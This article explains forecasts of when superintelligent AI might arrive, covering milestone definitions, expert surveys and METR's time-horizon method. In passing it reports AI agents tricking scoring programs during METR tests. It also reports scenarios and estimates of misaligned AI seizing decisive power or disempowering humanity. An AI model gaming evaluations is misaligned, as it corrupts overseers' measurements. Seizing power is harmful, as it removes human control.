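# How soon superintelligent AI might arrive, and whether society can adapt in time

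## What counts as superintelligence, and what does a forecast of its arrival say?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Some of the largest AI companies are openly trying to, and researchers disagree about whether they will succeed within a year or two, in a few decades or not at all. They also disagree about whether laws, institutions and everyday habits could adjust in time. Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters define superintelligence differently. One may mean a system that writes all of a company's software, while another means one that outperforms whole organisations.

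### Superintelligence and AGI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

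Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, set a similar standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom left open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would have conscious experience, as the extract in *AI as IA* (2025) shows. His definition does require breadth. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a protein-folding program does something no biochemist can do by hand, but neither qualifies. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for such systems. "Virtually all" also allows exceptions. The hypothetical superintelligence in that paper outperforms people in 17 of 20 domains.

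It is fair to complain that this is vague. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, calls the definition "provocative but fuzzy" and recommends arguing about specific tasks, where people can at least agree on what good performance would be. Others have moved the bar itself. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, picture a system more capable than large organisations of humans. That is a stiffer requirement than beating any single expert, since a company of ten thousand people can pool knowledge that none of them has alone. (ASI, for artificial superintelligence, is the common abbreviation.)

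Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence, and the term is used even more loosely. It means AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) defines it as AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can, and criticizes the frequent use of "AGI" and "superintelligence" as synonyms. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test.

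The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 when the question was about unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 when it was about automating all human occupations. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) reports both figures. It describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario that lays out, date by date, how superhuman AI might arrive. The group has mostly stopped using the term "AGI" and instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones.

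### The ladder of milestones

Four of those milestones matter most. The wording below follows the group's model and its later updates.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading developer would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A developer would sooner rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI |
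| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all intellectual tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional |

The step from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher depends on what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder lets a company set up experiments much faster, but unlike a superhuman AI researcher, it may still be poor at judging which ones are worth the computer time.

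Both of these rungs concern AI research only. The third covers everything else that people do with their minds, and *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* gives a concrete test for it. Suppose the system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It counts as top-expert-dominating if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. Because there may not be enough chips to run copies for all of these jobs at once, it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's AI computing capacity.

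The definition of superintelligence covers the same jobs but requires an AI to exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 on some scale of skill and the best human 150, a superintelligence has to score 250. The "median professional" is a hypothetical person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. Without that adjustment, the bar would be higher in crowded professions than in small ones. The factor of two is arbitrary, but forecasters who accept it are at least predicting the same event.

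The definitions don't specify how long each step takes. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reserves "timelines" for the time until an automated coder or superhuman AI researcher, and "takeoff" for the time from there to superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz instead applies "superintelligence" to systems that fully automate AI research, two rungs lower on the AI Futures ladder. Comparing two people's dates therefore means first checking which rung each is talking about.

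### Training, agents and effective compute

In 1965 Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each attempt, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly so that the prediction would have been better. Later, the network attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. People or automatic checkers score the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

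A language model produces text. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, takes a step such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next step. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrated the difference with office work. The AIs of 2024 could turn bullet points into an email, whereas coding agents take instructions over workplace chat and make substantial changes to software on their own.

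Training costs computation, which developers count in single arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* puts GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at about 3 × 10²³ operations and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. The raw count misses half of the story, though, because researchers also find methods that get the same ability out of less computation. Effective compute puts the two together:

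effective compute = training computation × software efficiency

Effective compute is the computation someone would need to match a new model using the training methods of a fixed reference date. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and its methods need only a third as much for a given result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Forecasters like the measure because it lets them ask what happens if the supply of chips slows while research continues, or the reverse. In most runs of the AI Futures model, software accounts for the larger part of the progress toward AGI.

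### Three different dates

Two people who agree on the level of capability may still mean different things by the date they forecast. Mowshowitz lists six kinds of date that people call "timelines", three of which come up very often.

The first is the date on which a capability exists somewhere, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second is the date on which it changes daily life, which depends on how fast firms, hospitals, schools and governments adopt it. These dates could be far apart. For example, a system would pass the test for top-expert-dominating AI if it *could* automate 95% of remote jobs, even if people still held all of them. The third is the date of what Mowshowitz calls the Point of No Return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. This could come before the second date if an AI system, or a small group in control of one, gained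 decisive power before most people noticed much difference at work.

Journalists have confused forecasts of a leap in AI capability with forecasts of human extinction. The magazine *Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", about Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the leap in capability happens in 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay released with the scenario, AI with the wrong goals could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

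Forecasters' own records can also mix predictions of different events. The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018. The entry for November 2020 is 2030, but at the time he wrote that he saw about a 50% chance of the point of no return by then. The entry for November 2023 rests on an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. These are different events, though he may expect them to happen close together.

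### Most likely year and median

No serious forecaster claims to know the year. What they offer is a probability distribution, a way of dividing 100% among all the years in which the event might happen. Take an invented forecast for some milestone:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
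| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later | 45% | – |

If the last 45% is spread so thinly that no later year gets more than a few per cent, the most likely year (the mode) is 2027, which has 20%. The forecaster still thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median is the year in which the running total reaches one half. The total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 55% at the end of 2030, so the median is 2030. The same forecast can therefore be accurately reported as "most likely in 2027" or "even odds by 2030".

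Forecasts of AI milestones tend to have this lopsided shape because the event cannot happen earlier than now but can come very late. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty.

*AI 2027* illustrates this gap. When work on the scenario began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. A footnote gave the later medians, and a more prominent note to the same effect followed in November 2025.

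When the group published new forecasts at the turn of 2026, several newspapers still compared the old most likely year with the new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, roughly two and a half years. The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later, but by counting from 2027 they overstated the shift by a year. Arguably, though, readers were always going to take a scenario with a year in its title as a prediction of that year, whatever the footnotes said.

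### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many forecasts also depend on a condition that people tend to omit when repeating them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition covers only deliberate restraint, such as a pause or an agreement on pacing (slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it). Forecasters still have to account for shortages of chips, electricity or money in their probability distributions.

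To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose the invented forecast above gives a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if there is no slowdown. Suppose also that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies slow things down, and that the milestone would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The overall probability is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20%, or 44.5%. The reader's median therefore falls after 2030, even though the reader and the forecaster agree about the technology.

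Because such forecasts are conditional, they are awkward to score afterwards. Lifland and colleagues also called for a pause or substantial pacing in the same post. If developers took that advice and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

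## How soon do forecasters expect superintelligence?

As of late 2026, forecasts of when AI will outperform human experts in every field range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Most of the early dates come from people who follow AI development closely and revised their views in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was making progress about twice as fast as before. The late dates come mainly from large surveys of experts, who answered before METR's estimate appeared.

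### Forecasts that centre on 2027

The AI Futures Project's November update gives 2027 as its authors' shared forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of AI that dominates top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The calculations in the November update produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for that milestone, so 2027 is the group's overall judgement after weighing several methods.

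In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "something like maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. He heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Such systems would also meet the lower milestones, so his forecast implies at least the same chance that AI will match the best experts in every field within a year. This puts him near the AI Futures Project. He put the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the year nearer 10% than 1%.

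His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had changed his mind a few days earlier. At the start of 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field to follow soon after, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but on the AI Futures ladder it is top-expert-dominating AI, one rung below superintelligence.

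AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel expects AI to make similar progress in AI research.

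Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

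### What the developers expect

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can set an ambitious target without thinking it will probably meet it. OpenAI's "automated AI researcher" may also be a less demanding standard than the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher.

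Senior staff at several companies have made looser claims, without giving dates. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. Shengjia Zhao went further in a comment published with the statement, writing that the leading labs were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

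People who work for these companies know about unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate, since investors and recruits are drawn to a company that seems close to a breakthrough. Their record so far gives some reason to take them seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

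### Researchers who expect a longer wait

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but he later became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects mainly to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, so its results don't show whether AI that automated its own field would then stall elsewhere for lack of data from other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not examined it closely enough to commit himself. He also doubts that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up. He gives no date of his own.

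Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough over the next three years to fit roughly a decade of progress into months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Even with these lower odds, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and steer robots through simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

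Other researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI at all. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026; Kokotajlo has since replaced the forecast in the headline) cites a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. Of the 475 researchers who took part, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone could hold that view and still expect AGI within ten years through a method not yet invented. The survey also came before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind.

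Those results have not settled the matter either. Patel quotes a recent essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who grants that AI is starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or discover deep new areas of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. He adds that AI developers mainly want to know which changes make training more efficient, and rarely need new theory to find out. Kokotajlo thinks the limits of current methods will be temporary. Today's models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, but he expects such weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI is doing the research.

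### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The newest large survey gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to meet two conditions:

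- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

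The 2050 figure applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting it. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050. If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, the overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it shows that the panel typically expects AGI later than the headline date suggests.

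On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have affected society at least as much as agriculture did, and another 35% chance that its effect will be comparable to electricity's.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the panel's earlier forecasts with warnings from the heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. The vast majority of the forecasts fell "far short" of those warnings.

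Visitors to forecasting websites tend to give earlier dates than this panel. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, the median in July 2026 was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a "general" one. According to the Longterm Wiki, the second question requires a single system to pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's), show skill at robotics and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. A system could do all of this and still be unable to replace human workers, so the November 2030 date is not a forecast of superintelligence. The median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) also moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to April 2033 by February 2026, before returning to 2030 by July.

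Participants in a 2025 survey gave a similar date for a harder milestone. Their median forecast for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who seek out such surveys may well be unusually interested in fast AI progress.

### The current forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
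|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Development does not slow |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
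| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Not likely in 2027 | None stated |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Runaway progress from automated AI research | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with no probability attached |
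| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI system | Median November 2030 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |

### How the wording of a question moves the answer

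Some of the spread in forecasts has nothing to do with what people believe about AI. The best evidence for this comes from a survey that is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The medians from the previous section, 2047 and 2116, both come from this survey.

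The 2047 group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The researchers told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date ought to be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The researchers had also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

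Differences of opinion cannot easily explain this, because the researchers assigned the questions at random. Grace and colleagues do not know what does, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a hard-to-automate job in detail makes full automation seem further off.

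Another change of wording had a smaller but still large effect. Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% or 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines better than humans at every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group's at 34, or about 2040 and 2057. The well-known figure of 2047 combines the two.

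The survey also included something close to a question about superintelligence. Participants imagined that machines had become better than humans at every task, then estimated the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty. Patel and the AI Futures Project expect the later steps to follow far more quickly.

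Survey results depend on who takes part as well as on what they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. But comparing response rates cannot detect a bias that arises earlier, when people who expect a lot from AI choose to work in it.

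### How much of the spread is real disagreement?

Among the forecasters who take 2027 seriously, much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different milestones. Patel's 2030 date is for superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher. Patel thinks AI could match the best human researchers within months. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project are also closer than the title of his essay suggests. The project's probability range for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 starts at 35%, and someone who puts the chance that low doesn't expect it in 2027 either. Tadepalli and the project do disagree about whether progress in AI research would carry over to other fields.

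Different milestones cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's AGI needs less skill than the project's top-expert-dominating AI, since it only has to beat a very good professional and may fail at a tenth of the tasks. It must also be on sale, affordable and recognised by most of the panel, which could add some years. Yet the panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%), while the project gives the more skilled system at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

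Timing may explain part of this gap. The experts answered in the spring, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and some would probably give earlier dates today. They also had to allow for wars, bans and pauses, whereas the AI Futures Project leaves out deliberate slowdowns. But in August Kokotajlo already gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so the two groups were far apart before the latest news.

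Experts on the panel also differ widely. In 2025, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at around 81%, and another quarter put it at about 30%. Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the same holds for the arrival of AGI, the experts would still give a wide range of dates even if they resolved their disagreements.

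Erdil and Kokotajlo come closest to disagreeing directly, because they gave probabilities for the same event over the same few years. They differ over whether, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly the same real-world data, better AI can keep finding large improvements or will soon run short of them. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make a long run of improvements likely. But they agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that at either probability the world needs a plan it does not yet have.

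## How are the forecasts made?

Surveys collect people's judgements, but most other forecasts of AI milestones extend a trend. The forecaster picks something measurable, works out how fast it is growing and decides what level would count as the milestone, then calculates when the trend would reach that level.

An earlier method, biological anchors, based forecasts on computing power. In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do what a human brain does. She based one estimate on the computation a brain performs while growing up, and another on all the computation in the evolution of animal brains. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. The estimates of the computation needed differed by many powers of ten, and none depended much on what existing AI systems could do. Newer methods start from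 measurements of those systems.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, an estimate of the longest task an AI can handle, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on AI tests are hard to relate to anything outside the test.

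METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The specialists have about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long, because the square root of 1 × 4 is 2.

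METR relies on an expert's estimate for tasks that have no usable human completion time, perhaps because too few people succeeded. These make up 29% of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

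log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, while β determines how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Its odds of success therefore fall from 4 to 1 at 25 minutes to even at 137 minutes, which is about 2.5 doublings of task length, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.76. At that rate, its chance of completing a task of roughly four and a half hours would be 36%.

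A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, such as freelancers, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

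### From a horizon to a date

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. If an AI has an 8-hour horizon and automating a programmer's job takes a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 250, which is about eight doublings. That would take 56 months at seven months per doubling and 32 months at four, so the difference in growth rate alone moves the date by two years.

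Recent evidence supports the faster rate. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's newest estimate, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour horizon takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take 20 months, until the summer of 2028.

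Errors in the human times affect this calculation less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or four to five months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to recruit more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

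Deciding what horizon would count as an automated coder is harder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years. In April he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, the change brings the date forward by about six months. Using the 80% horizon moves the date back. If today's models had the same gap between the two horizons as GPT-5, the 2028 date above would move to the spring of 2029. By August, the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

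Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last. Those who expect this argue that an AI able to plan and correct its own work for a year needs few new skills to keep going for two. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Eight doublings then take 23 months instead of 32, and after 40 months the horizon becomes infinite, meaning that the AI can do any task a person can, however long. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the same eight would take 46 months.

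Shrinking doubling times suggest that growth keeps accelerating, but a single speed-up could also produce them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and capabilities, found a clear acceleration on several measures around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation and can no longer grow faster than the total. METR's latest figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

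The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Outside that range, equal multiples of human time bring roughly equal increases in difficulty. This pattern supports extrapolating from today's horizons, at least within the range of existing tasks.

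### Why new models are harder to measure

METR's existing tasks are too short to measure the best models. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, but the best models now solve nearly all of the existing ones.

The estimates had already become very uncertain by early 2026. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and their human completion times were guessed more often than those of shorter tasks. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare, since timing two specialists on each of fifty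 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described capabilities that were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

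In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. METR now rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But grades like these don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

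### Do the test tasks resemble real work?

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most jobs. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. AI companies also have good reasons to train models for the kinds of work in the set. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in one important range were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI has openly targeted. That range contained only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably.

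The sharpest criticism uses data from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with AI's performance on research work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

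These ratios are uncertain for several reasons. Naam did not have METR measurements for the models and estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many AI tests. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less data and may be ahead. Finally, some real assignments can be impossible, for instance because their instructions contradict each other. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect worker would barely reach an 80% success rate.

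OpenAI reports that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret that gap, according to Newsroom America.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay automation, by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the trend on test tasks is a poor guide to dates as well as to present ability. Four months of data from one company is too little to show whether it will.

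### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project has partly moved away from time horizons because of these problems. For coding, it now prefers to measure uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1, which it expects to grow roughly exponentially.

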